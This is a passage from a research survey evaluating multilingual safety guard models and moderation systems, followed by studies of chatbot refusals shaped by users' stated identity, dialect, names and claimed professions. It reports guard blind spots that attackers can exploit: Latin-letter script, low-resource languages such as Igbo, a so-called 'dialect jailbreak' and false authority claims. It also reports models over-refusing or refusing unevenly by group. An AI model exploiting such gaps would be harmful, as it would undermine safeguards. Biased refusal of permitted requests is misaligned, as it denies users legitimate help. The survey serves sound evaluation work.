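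Astroware is also assessing its own product. Its developers reviewed 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors against their own safety policy and judged that 77% of the misses were labeling mistakes in the benchmarks. One benchmark, for example, labels "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting these labels reduces the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of the corrections are clearly reasonable, and the developers agreed that 97% of the false positives they reviewed were real errors. But they reviewed only the cases that counted against the guard. If the benchmarks often label harmless prompts as harmful, some of the guard's apparent successes are also false positives, which a full review would have counted. Sabadin and colleagues tested five moderation systems in eleven languages but did not include HaloGuard.

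### Two other guards built on translation

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, used a simpler method. They machine-translated all the safe and unsafe examples in a labelled English dataset into 12 other languages. This keeps the proportion of harmful examples the same in every language, so script cannot predict the label even without counterfactual pairs. To cover 100 languages, they started from a model that represents related languages in similar ways, sorted the languages into eight clusters, and trained on one or two from each. The larger CREST model's average F1 is 86.3% in English and between 82.6% and 86.3% in eleven less-resourced languages it was not trained on.

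Those tests also used machine translation, so they mostly show that the guard recognises translated English prompts. The results are F1 scores without separate false-positive rates, so they don't establish whether CREST over-flags any language. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark not made by translation, F1 was only 69.4% for the smaller model and 56.8% for the larger one. Bansal and Mishra cite this result as a sign of what translated data lacks.

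In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for English and ten South Asian languages. They wanted it to recognise local harms, such as caste-based abuse. Many of their "culture-adaptive" examples came from a dataset that Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) created at Nvidia for *CultureGuard*. For that dataset, a language model rewrote English prompts about one culture to suit another, and Google Translate translated them into languages including Hindi. Bramhecha's team then translated the Hindi versions into the other languages. A Tamil example about Indian society may therefore have begun as an English prompt about somewhere else.

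To check for translation errors, Joshi and colleagues translated each example back into English and kept it only if an English guard gave it the same label as the original. This removes many examples whose meaning has changed, but it depends on what the English guard can recognise. Rewriting the prompts for local cultures raised the average F1 on their benchmarks only from 81.7% to 82.8%.

In its developers' tests, IndicGuard's average F1 was 88.0% for prompts, but 85.2% for the culture-adaptive ones. The developers also report that it never flagged a harmless prompt on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with harmful ones for contrast. But the other percentages they give are possible only if they counted 449 of the 450 prompts as unsafe and one as safe, so the result is almost no evidence about over-flagging.

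### What translation leaves out

An outside test of IndicGuard found a weakness in how it handles script. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) took prompts in Bangla and added two versions of each, one in Latin letters and one mixed with words from English, Hindi or Urdu. Many Bangla speakers write in these ways online. The paper tested IndicGuard alongside Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, a guard for 17 languages.

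| Unsafe prompts that the guard passed | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

IndicGuard and PolyGuard miss roughly twice as many harmful prompts when the prompts are written in Latin letters. This is the opposite of HaloGuard's early fault, because the familiar script makes harmful prompts look safer. The miss rates include offensive remarks that do not ask for harmful help, which a guard might reasonably pass, but the same remarks appear in both scripts, so they cannot explain the difference.

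Standard translation does not produce this kind of writing. HaloGuard's developers told their translating models to write Hindi in Devanagari script and never in Latin letters, and they acknowledge that the guard only partly covers mixed-language prompts. Kabir and colleagues tested how much such coverage matters by training their own classifier on one written form at a time. When trained only on Bangla script, it had an F1 of 87.2% on that script but 39.4% on text in Latin letters. Training on all three written forms raised the F1 on Latin letters to 84.4%.

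Translated prompts also miss harms that the English originals don't cover. BanglaSafe, one of the sources for the Bangla test, draws on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, and its categories include forged certificates and *hundi*, an informal system for transferring money. Six general language models responded appropriately to 53.9% of its prompts in Bangla script, compared with 68% to 83% for the other sources, most of which consist of translated or adapted English prompts. BanglaSafe contributed only 108 test prompts, and most of the models were small or more than a year old, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

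The same limit applies to harmless language. HaloGuard's training data includes English idioms that sound violent, such as "killer feature", to teach the guard that they are harmless. Translating these idioms does not add the ones that Hindi or Thai speakers use. This gap could contribute to the over-flagging in those languages, but nobody has tested this.

Harmless examples are a weak point in the Bangla study as well. Its classifier labelled no more than 1% of unsafe prompts as safe in any written form. But 576 of the 698 harmless test prompts were customer complaints that the researchers had made from product reviews with fixed templates, and the training data came from the same sources. The classifier labelled all 576 correctly, but it could have learned to recognise the templates, much as the early HaloGuard learned to recognise a script. On LinguaSafe, which has both harmless and harmful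 prompts, it chose the correct risk level out of four for only 78.3% of the prompts in Bangla script.

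## Five moderation systems tested in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available moderation systems built by others, whereas the guard models in the previous section were mostly tested by their own developers. They ran the systems on hateful and harmless statements in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than native speakers at telling the two kinds of statement apart. The larger guard models did much better than the simpler systems in nine languages, but they were close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

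### Judging what a message does

Sabadin and colleagues blame both over-flagging and under-protection on judging harm by its surface form. They would prefer systems that recognise what a message does, such as asking for secrecy, demanding payment or cutting someone off from friends. People do these things in every language, although the words differ.

Their example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It is a grooming tactic when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless when the sender is an older sibling planning a surprise present. A system that receives only the text has to treat both cases alike.

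The argument leads to two predictions. A system that recognises what messages do should rank harmful messages above harmless lookalikes about as well as a native speaker can, in every language it covers. Its performance should also vary less between languages than that of a system that relies on wording. The study tests only part of the first prediction, by checking whether existing systems fall short of native speakers. It included no system built to recognise behaviour, and Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with pairs like the secrecy example for grooming, coercion or scams. Their claim that such a system would treat languages more evenly is therefore still a hypothesis. They also have an interest in it through Tuteliq, which develops such systems, although they tested none of its products.

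### The cases and the systems

The English cases came from HateCheck. The cases in the other ten languages came from a later suite, described in *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022). Native-speaking experts adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, and three native speakers checked each adapted case. Most cases came from templates that the experts filled with different group names.

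Sabadin and colleagues used two kinds of case. The hateful ones, about 140 per language, disparage a group without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones, about 900 per language, look like hate. Some quote a hateful remark to condemn it, while others negate a hateful statement, mention a group neutrally or swear in a friendly way. The offensive words are mostly in the harmless cases, which makes the test hard for any system that relies on vocabulary.

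The simplest of the five systems is a keyword lexicon, which flags any message that contains a listed offensive word. The second is a toxicity classifier trained on eight of the eleven languages. The other three are guard models: the 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, and the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard, which was trained on all eleven languages.

Qwen3Guard can call a message safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial messages as unsafe and its loose mode treats them as safe, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe" verdicts as flags. If they had also counted "controversial" ones, the small version would have flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless cases in ten of the languages.

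### Ranking compared with native speakers

Error rates depend on where a system's threshold lies, so the researchers also measured how well each system ranks the cases. They used a statistic called AUC, short for "area under the curve". If someone picks one hateful and one harmless case at random, AUC is the chance that the system gives the hateful one the higher score, counting a tie as half:

AUC = P(hateful score > harmless score) + ½ P(scores equal)

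A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The lexicon and the human annotators give only a yes or a no, so their AUC equals balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases they flag and the share of harmless cases they clear. In English, the lexicon flags 39.3% of the hateful cases and clears 47.3% of the harmless ones, which gives an AUC of 0.43, worse than guessing.

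| AUC or balanced accuracy | Average of nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword lexicon | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaker annotators | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The 51 combinations that fell short did so by 6 to 55 percentage points. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and all three guard models in French. The French result is weak evidence that the guards perform well, because the French annotators labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful and reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.70.

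AUC also tends to overstate how well a system works in practice, because it includes thresholds that the system does not use. PolyGuard's AUC in English is 0.87. At the threshold used in the test, it caught 99.3% of the hateful cases but also flagged 60.7% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.69. An operator could probably improve the balanced accuracy by raising the threshold.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still decide largely on surface form. The lexicon does so by design. The evidence for the guard models is less direct, because a low AUC shows that a system confuses two kinds of case but not why. The mistakes partly support their conclusion. The small Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of the statements that quote or mention hate in order to condemn it, as we would expect if it relied on hateful wording. But the larger Qwen3Guard, with an AUC of 0.84 in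 English, must be using much more than offensive words, because in this test those words tend to indicate the wrong answer.

The average score across the other nine languages rises from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the two larger guards, while the Arabic and Hindi scores hardly change. In both Arabic and Hindi, the larger Qwen3Guard misses more hate than the small one. Native speakers separate the cases well, so the cases themselves are readable. In Hindi, the older toxicity classifier ranks the cases better than any of the guards.

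Röttger and colleagues had already found in 2022 that a model fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese performed worst in Arabic and Hindi. The main error then was over-flagging. The model labelled 60% of positive Hindi statements about protected groups as hateful, compared with 19% of Italian ones.

Script may explain much of the Hindi result. The suite has no Hindi cases in Devanagari, the usual script, so the test cannot separate the effect of language from that of script. Bramhecha and colleagues report that their guard's average F1 on prompts in ten South Asian languages is only 1.2 points below its English score. But in the Bangla test described earlier, the same guard missed about twice as many harmful prompts in Latin letters as in Bangla script. A guard that learned mainly from formal Arabic might similarly struggle with the suite's Egyptian Arabic cases, but nobody has tested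 this.

### When one error replaces the other

The systems also differ in how their errors fall across languages:

| | Harmless flagged: English | Arabic | Hindi | Hate missed: English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword lexicon | 52.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 43.9% | 57.7% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 43.4% | 22.7% | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
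| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

Sabadin and colleagues call it "coupling" when languages with more false positives have fewer misses. They measure it with a rank correlation, which is −1 if the two orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. For the lexicon, it is −0.91. Its word list covers English well and Arabic badly, so English speakers get the false flags and Arabic speakers get almost no protection. A longer list only trades misses for false positives. When the researchers put very common words back into the English list, false positives rose from 52.7% to 70.2% and misses fell from 60.7% to 45.7%.

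The classifier's two error rates are also correlated, at −0.73, but for a different reason. It gives a typical harmless case a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, but applies the same threshold of 0.5 to both. This has much the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each language, though unintentionally. As a result, the classifier misses more hate in French (54.3%, against 24.6% in Portuguese) and raises more false flags in Portuguese (57.8%, against 41.9% in French).

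The small Qwen3Guard shows no clear coupling. It flags 40% to 50% of harmless cases in every language except Hindi, and the languages differ mainly in how much hate it misses. A system can therefore show no coupling and still wrongly flag harmless speakers of nearly every language at a similarly high rate.

### A language that looks fairly treated

Suppose an auditor gives the small Qwen3Guard 1,000 harmless and 1,000 hateful messages like those in the test, first in English and then in Hindi written in Latin letters.

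The guard makes fewer false accusations in Hindi than in English because it flags fewer Hindi messages of any kind. At the measured rates, it wrongly flags 227 of the harmless Hindi messages and 413 of the harmless English ones, but it also catches only 279 of the hateful messages in Hindi, compared with 850 in English. An auditor who counted only false positives would miss this gap in detection and conclude that the guard treats Hindi speakers almost twice as well as English speakers.

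A hateful English message is about 2.1 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 850/413). In Hindi the ratio is about 1.2 (279/227), so a flag is very weak evidence that a message is hateful.

The lexicon is the extreme case. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, but the test messages are in Latin letters, so it matches nothing. Its false-positive rate is therefore 0%, but it misses every hateful message.

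### Gaps that arise by chance

Comparing a system's best and worst results across many languages exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose a system's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and a test has 100 cases per language. By chance, some measured rates will be above 10% and others below. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 9.2 percentage points. It averaged 4.6 points with 400 cases per language, and 11.1 points with 20 languages and 100 cases in each.

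To test whether the gap between the highest and lowest languages' rates could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the results among the languages thousands of times and compared the real gap with the gaps that shuffling produced. The usual method, a bootstrap confidence interval, does not work here because the gap can never be negative. In the simulations, the interval never included zero when the true gap was zero. The researchers shuffled whole templates because cases from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so its roughly 140 cases carry less information than 140 independent cases would.

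In this check, the differences in missed hate are larger than chance would give. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap between English and Hindi is 68.6 points, where chance would give about 23.5. For PolyGuard it is 39.3 points, where chance would give 12.7. The differences in over-flagging are no larger than chance would give. The gap is 11.2 points against 11.6 by chance for Qwen3Guard, and 12.3 against 12.6 for PolyGuard.

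This weakens one of the paper's more striking findings, that PolyGuard makes both errors most often in the same language. With Hindi set aside, PolyGuard misses the most hate in Arabic (15.9%, against at most 5.7% in the other nine languages), and that difference is larger than chance would explain. It also flags the most harmless cases in Arabic, but German is only 3.6 points behind, and the shuffling test cannot distinguish PolyGuard's over-flagging in any language from chance. PolyGuard clearly protects Arabic speakers less, but it is uncertain whether it also silences them more than other people.

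Sabadin and colleagues list several other limits. The cases are invented and mostly built from templates. Experts adapted them separately, so some languages may have harder cases. The three guard models are meant to screen requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some systems may have trained on it, which would make them look better than they are. None of the eleven languages is among those with very little training data, so the differences between languages are probably larger in practice.

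### Llama Guard and false news in eight languages

Igbo, a Nigerian language, has far less data. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard on requests to write articles about false claims. They collected the claims from fact-checkers in eight parts of the world, turned them into 440 templates and filled these with names from 195 countries. This gave more than 80,000 prompts in each of eight languages.

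| Prompts flagged as unsafe | English | Urdu | Nepali | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 4.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 6.1% | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.6% | 50.3% | 42.2% | 9.1% |

The third version added a category for defamation, which the researchers think explains most of the improvement. Urdu and Nepali gained about as much as English did, but the gap between English and Igbo grew from 3.7 to 33.5 points. Attackers can exploit any language in which a guard often misses harm.

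Llama Guard's rates are low in every language partly because some of the prompts fit none of its categories of harm. One example is a request for an article claiming that full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration. This mismatch cannot explain the result for Igbo, since the prompts are the same in each language.

The Urdu figures need the opposite caution from the Hindi ones. Every prompt in this test asks for misinformation, so the test measures misses but not false positives. Llama Guard 3 may recognise false claims better in Urdu than in English, or it may just flag Urdu prompts more often, whether the claims are false or not. Khan and colleagues also wrote 400 matching prompts about true claims, which could have settled the question, but they used them to test a fact-checking system and not the guards.

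### High precision and low recall

Two other common measures can hide the same problem. Precision is the share of a monitor's flags that are right, and recall is the share of harmful cases it catches. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) compared their own guard model, built at Ant Group, with others on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic and harmless prompts.

| | Precision | Recall |
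|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger, loose mode | 97.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger, strict mode | 89.9% | 83.2% |
| SingGuard, 8 billion parameters | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Llama Guard 3 is nearly always right when it flags a prompt, but it misses seven in ten harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues say that several guards reach high precision by flagging too little in languages other than English. Their table combines all the languages, however, so it doesn't show which ones account for the low recall.

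Precision also looks high here because harmful prompts are common in the test. The accuracy figures in the same table imply that about 75% of the prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would still have 75% precision. They also imply the false-positive rates. When Qwen3Guard switches from loose to strict mode, its precision falls by only eight points, but the share of harmless prompts it flags rises from about 3% to about 29%. On a service where 1% of prompts were harmful, only about 6.5% of flags would be correct even for Llama Guard 3, which flags about 4% of harmless prompts.

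A low false-positive rate can mislead in the same way. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from AI regulations in 13 language settings. On the test's more carefully disguised requests, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged almost none of the harmless ones but caught only 4% of the harmful ones. The researchers therefore highlighted the best false-positive rates only among models that caught at least half of the harmful requests. Some misses may be disagreements about policy, since most guards did not receive the local rules that defined harm in the test.

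### Ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested moderation systems on conversations about topics such as health, religion and politics in six African countries. The work started with questions from 155 local experts, including doctors, teachers and lawyers. For each question, language models wrote a set of rules, one conversation that follows them and one that breaks them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten African languages.

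| F1 | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| PolyGuard | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| CultureGuard | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (a general model) | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

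Nearly every model did worse outside English, so a strong English score does not show that a guard will work in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes the same point. Larger models were not always safer. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's guard for written policies, scored almost the same in English, but the larger one scored 26 points lower than the smaller one when everything was in an African language.

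PolyGuard has the smallest gap between English and the African languages, but only because it does badly everywhere, so the gap alone is a poor basis for choosing a guard. PolyGuard misses more violations in English than in the other languages. If half of the conversations break the rules, as the design implies, a guard that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of 66.7%. PolyGuard is below that in all three columns, and CultureGuard is barely above it in the last.

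Translation errors probably explain part of the drop. The researchers removed translations that scored poorly on an automatic check, but native speakers reviewed samples in only four of the ten languages. The ranking of individual languages is even less reliable. When everything was in an African language, the models misjudged 44% of the conversations in Nyanja and 24% of those in Swahili, but the Nyanja figure comes from 39 test conversations and the Swahili figure from 435.

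## Names, stated identity and dialect in chatbot refusals

A chatbot that can refuse requests acts as its own monitor, and each refusal is a flag. Besides the request itself, the chatbot often has information about the user, who may mention a background or profession, give a name, or write in a dialect. Tests since 2024 show that stated identity changes how often some models refuse, but the groups refused most often differ from model to model. Names alone make little difference to newer models' decisions. Dialect matters more, although a recent claim that it nearly eliminates refusals is based on one small model.

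### Refusals that follow the user's biography

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation opened with a short biography of an invented user, followed by a request that the model sometimes refused. Some requests were for restricted information, such as how people cheat in tests, and others were for arguments in favour of left-wing or right-wing policies.

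Stated politics had the clearest effect. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of right-wing requests from liberals and 44% of those from conservatives. It refused 68% of left-wing requests from conservatives and 40% of those from liberals. Stated politics did not significantly affect how often it refused requests for restricted information.

A user's favourite American football team also seemed to affect refusals. The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5% for restricted information, 7% for right-wing requests and 10% for left-wing ones. It also tended to treat fans of teams with conservative supporters like users who said they were conservative.

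The results for sports and demographics are weaker than those for politics. GPT-3.5 itself wrote the biographies, five for each identity, and different sets for the same ethnic group led to significantly different refusal rates for restricted information. The model refused such information more often to women and Asian Americans, but this may partly reflect the particular biographies used. Chargers fans had the highest refusal rate among fans of the league's 32 teams, but with that many teams, one will come out well above the rest by chance. Their rate was the highest for all three kinds of request, but the same biographies introduced all three, so a quirk in the biographies' wording would affect them all.

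Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested stated identity on newer models, though not sports teams. They gave each model biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, then asked it political questions from national election surveys. Most of the models refused fewer than 1% of the questions. Three refused often, and their rates depended on the user's politics:

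| Questions refused | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the questions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 5.4%. No trait in the biography changed either rate by more than five points. Gemini also often avoided answering by giving an overview of the issue instead of the requested rating. It gave no usable rating for 47% of questions from conservatives and 37% of those from liberals.

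The 2026 results confirm that a user's stated politics can change how often a model refuses. The survey questions don't ask for an argument, so they don't test whether models still refuse to argue for views the user opposes. The effect of race is inconsistent across models. Llama 3.1 refused Indigenous users most (43%, against 27% for white users), while Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused white users most (11.9% and 22.0%).

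Few people begin a chatbot conversation by describing who they are, but many chatbots now store details from earlier conversations. A user who once mentioned their politics or ethnicity could get different refusals much later without knowing why.

### Stating an identity and sounding like one

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that Claude withheld information more often from users whose biographies described them as less educated. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked whether such effects come from the identity itself or from stating it.

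The study tested every combination of two small open models (Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B), three groups (Black, white and Singaporean), two ways of signalling the group, and four topics (gender, race, religion and politics). It collected more than 24,000 responses. The 2,219 prompts were openings of Wikipedia sentences, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", which the model had to complete in one sentence.

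In the stated conditions, the instruction began with a biography describing the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man and a sales executive. The implied conditions had no biography. The instruction was in African American English (AAE) for the Black group and in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, for the Singaporean group. The white group's version was in standard English and also served as the control.

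Qwen refused nothing, so the refusal results are for Gemma alone, with 2,201 prompts in each condition:

| Prompts that Gemma refused | Identity stated | Identity implied |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 28.9% | 5.4% (AAE) |
| White | 20.7% | 4.5% (standard English, no biography) |
| Singaporean | 18.8% | 0.8% (Singlish) |

Haq and Saldías conclude that words such as "Black" trigger safety filters but dialect does not, and they call this effect a "dialect jailbreak". In their statistical model, dialect reduces the probability of refusal to near zero.

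The raw figures support a narrower conclusion, because the prompts that imply identity through dialect also leave out the biography. The control has no biography either, and Gemma refused it about as often as the AAE prompts (100 times, compared with 119). The fall from 28.9% to 5.4% therefore seems to come from leaving out the biography, not from writing in AAE. Only Singlish was refused clearly less often than the control, and since the study used a single wording for each dialect, something in that wording other than the dialect may be responsible.

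Most of these refusals were also not safety refusals. Of the 1,743 that Haq and Saldías counted, 1,705 asked the user to clarify or complete the prompt, and only 38 declined outright. The condition in which the user said he was white had the most outright refusals, with 15. The prompts were unfinished sentences, so a model might be more likely to treat the message as incomplete when the user has just introduced himself and asked for help.

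The researchers reply that the unfinished sentences were the same in every condition and that needless questions still burden the user. The second point is fair, but the first does not show that identity itself affected the results, because the instruction around the sentences changed. The best evidence that it did is the gap of eight percentage points between the stated Black and stated white conditions, whose prompts differed by one word.

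Another possible explanation is that developers do most safety training in standard English, so a model may not recognise a sensitive request in dialect. Haq and Saldías cite research that found AAE in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. But if this were the explanation, Gemma should have refused AAE less often than the control, and it did not. Also, only the instruction in each prompt was in dialect, while the sensitive part was in standard English.

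The word "jailbreak" also goes beyond the evidence. None of the prompts asked for anything harmful, so the study can't show whether dialect helps harmful requests succeed. A better test would use harmful and harmless requests, each in standard English and in dialect, and each with and without a biography. The responses to AAE and Singlish were more negative in tone than those to the white group, but only by 0.006 and 0.016 on a scale from zero to one.

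Two small open models, one of which never refused, are too few to support a general claim, and the Gemma family may be unusual. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to take on one of 15 identities and then rate how offensive a text was. False refusals fell from 87.4% in Llama2-13B to 0.1% in Llama3.2-3B, but rose from 0.2% in Gemma-7B to 13.2% in Gemma2-9B, and nearly all of the Gemma2 refusals disappeared when no identity was assigned. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of such identities, because the choice of model and task matters more. The result from the two small models might not even extend to the rest of Gemma 3, since the larger Gemma 3 27B refused fewer than 1% of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' survey questions, all of which came with a biography.

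Broader evidence also suggests that how users reveal their identity matters. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask GPT-5.2 and two small open models for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement, and measured how each cue changed the answers. When the type of cue was the same, the changes for Black and white users were almost identical (a correlation of about 0.98). Within one group, the changes were less alike across different types of cue (about 0.66), and dialect differed most from the others (about 0.49). These results concern advice rather than refusals.

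### When the request is about a group

Models can also treat groups differently when the group is the target of a request. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for hateful or demeaning requests and filled each with the names of 41 groups in turn. They sent the 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. In a typical pair of prompts, a model might refuse to write stereotypes about Mexican people but write them about French people.

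Every request was harmful, so a lower refusal rate for a group means the model protects it less. Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim and least often when the target was Taoist. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the lowest. Gemini and Llama refused requests about transgender people more often than those about men or women, but GPT-4o's refusal rates did not differ significantly by gender. When a request combined a group with a high refusal rate and one with a low rate, the refusal rate was usually close to the higher one.

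One possible reason is that the groups attacked most online also appear most often in safety training, so a model learns to treat their names as signs of harm. It might then refuse too many harmless requests about those groups, much as older toxicity classifiers flagged harmless comments that contained identity terms. The study included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether this happens.

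The speaker's identity can also affect refusals. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) swapped the speaker and the target in requests for humour and found that refusal rates changed, with an asymmetry above 20% for pairs such as white and Black or wealthy and poor. Some of this asymmetry may be reasonable, since a joke can do more harm in one direction than the other.

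### Tests that change only a name

A fairer test uses counterfactual pairs that differ only in a name. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, ran one on 11 models in ten kinds of decision, for example by replacing "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington". In some cases they changed another sign of identity instead. They counted how often the decision flipped:

| Type of decision | Decisions that flipped |
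|---|---|
| Content moderation | 4.7% |
| Insurance claims | 4.5% |
| Criminal justice | 3.7% |
| Lending | 0.0% |
| Average of all ten types | 2.2% |

Changing only punctuation or a single synonym flipped about 5% of decisions, so none of these effects can be distinguished from noise. Claude Opus 4.6 never changed its decision, and GPT-5.2 did so in 2% of cases. Changing a source's credentials had a larger effect (5.8% on average), especially on investment recommendations (22.6%).

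The moderation figure comes from only about 110 decisions across all the models, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10.5%. A flip rate also doesn't show which group the changed decisions hurt. In 200 further cases based on real criminal records, GPT-5.2 changed its decision 7.5% of the time, but the uncertainty range for that figure includes the 5% noise level.

A larger test of newer models also found little difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests, including one in which Black applicants' hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' on a five-point scale.

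The models might have treated the names equally because they recognised the test. When four applications differed only in the name, the models always ranked them as ties, and when asked later, they called the task a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed the names among applications of different quality. The models then described the task as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the names still had no significant effect. In hiring, the data rule out a ranking penalty larger than about 0.05 places out of four, but larger penalties in lending and triage could have gone undetected.

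Newer models therefore seem to make much the same decision whatever the name, but this does not extend to dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models to label short texts that differed only in a name or only in dialect. Replacing a white name with a Black one raised the share of texts labelled aggressive by 1.2 percentage points. Replacing standard English with AAE raised the share labelled toxic by 9.1 points and the share labelled angry by 15.3 points. A Black name raised the share of people labelled hireable by 3.1 points, while AAE lowered it by 30.5 points.

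The dialect results come from only 35 pairs of texts, but almost every model showed the same pattern. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can easily check for by swapping names, but left the less visible bias in place. His results also point in the opposite direction from the "dialect jailbreak", since a monitor that labels AAE as toxic would flag its speakers more often, as the 2019 toxicity classifiers did.

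A case file can contain group markers other than names. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) notes that official guidance encourages banks to consider residency status and the age of an account. A fraud monitor that uses these factors can single out international students even if it doesn't use their names.

### Why an unverified claim earns little trust

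Stating a legal profession can make a chatbot refuse more often, although users often state a profession because they expect it to help. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They gave four small open models harmless questions on sensitive subjects, with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". Legal roles made Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, a Swiss model, refuse roughly two to 20 times as often, while Qwen 3 hardly changed. When the task was to extract information from English versions of real Swiss court judgments, claiming to work for a supreme court raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma almost never refused this task, with or without the claim.

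*Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested requests related to eating disorders and found that falsely claiming professional authority made a Qwen model substantially more likely to comply. A Gemma model still refused most of the time.

Dishonest users can make such a claim as easily as honest ones, with almost no effort. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask a chatbot a certain legal question intend harm. At first, 20% of the harmless users say they are lawyers, and only 2% of the harmful ones do. The claim has a likelihood ratio of 2/20, or 0.1, so it lowers the odds that a user intends harm from 1:99 to 1:990.

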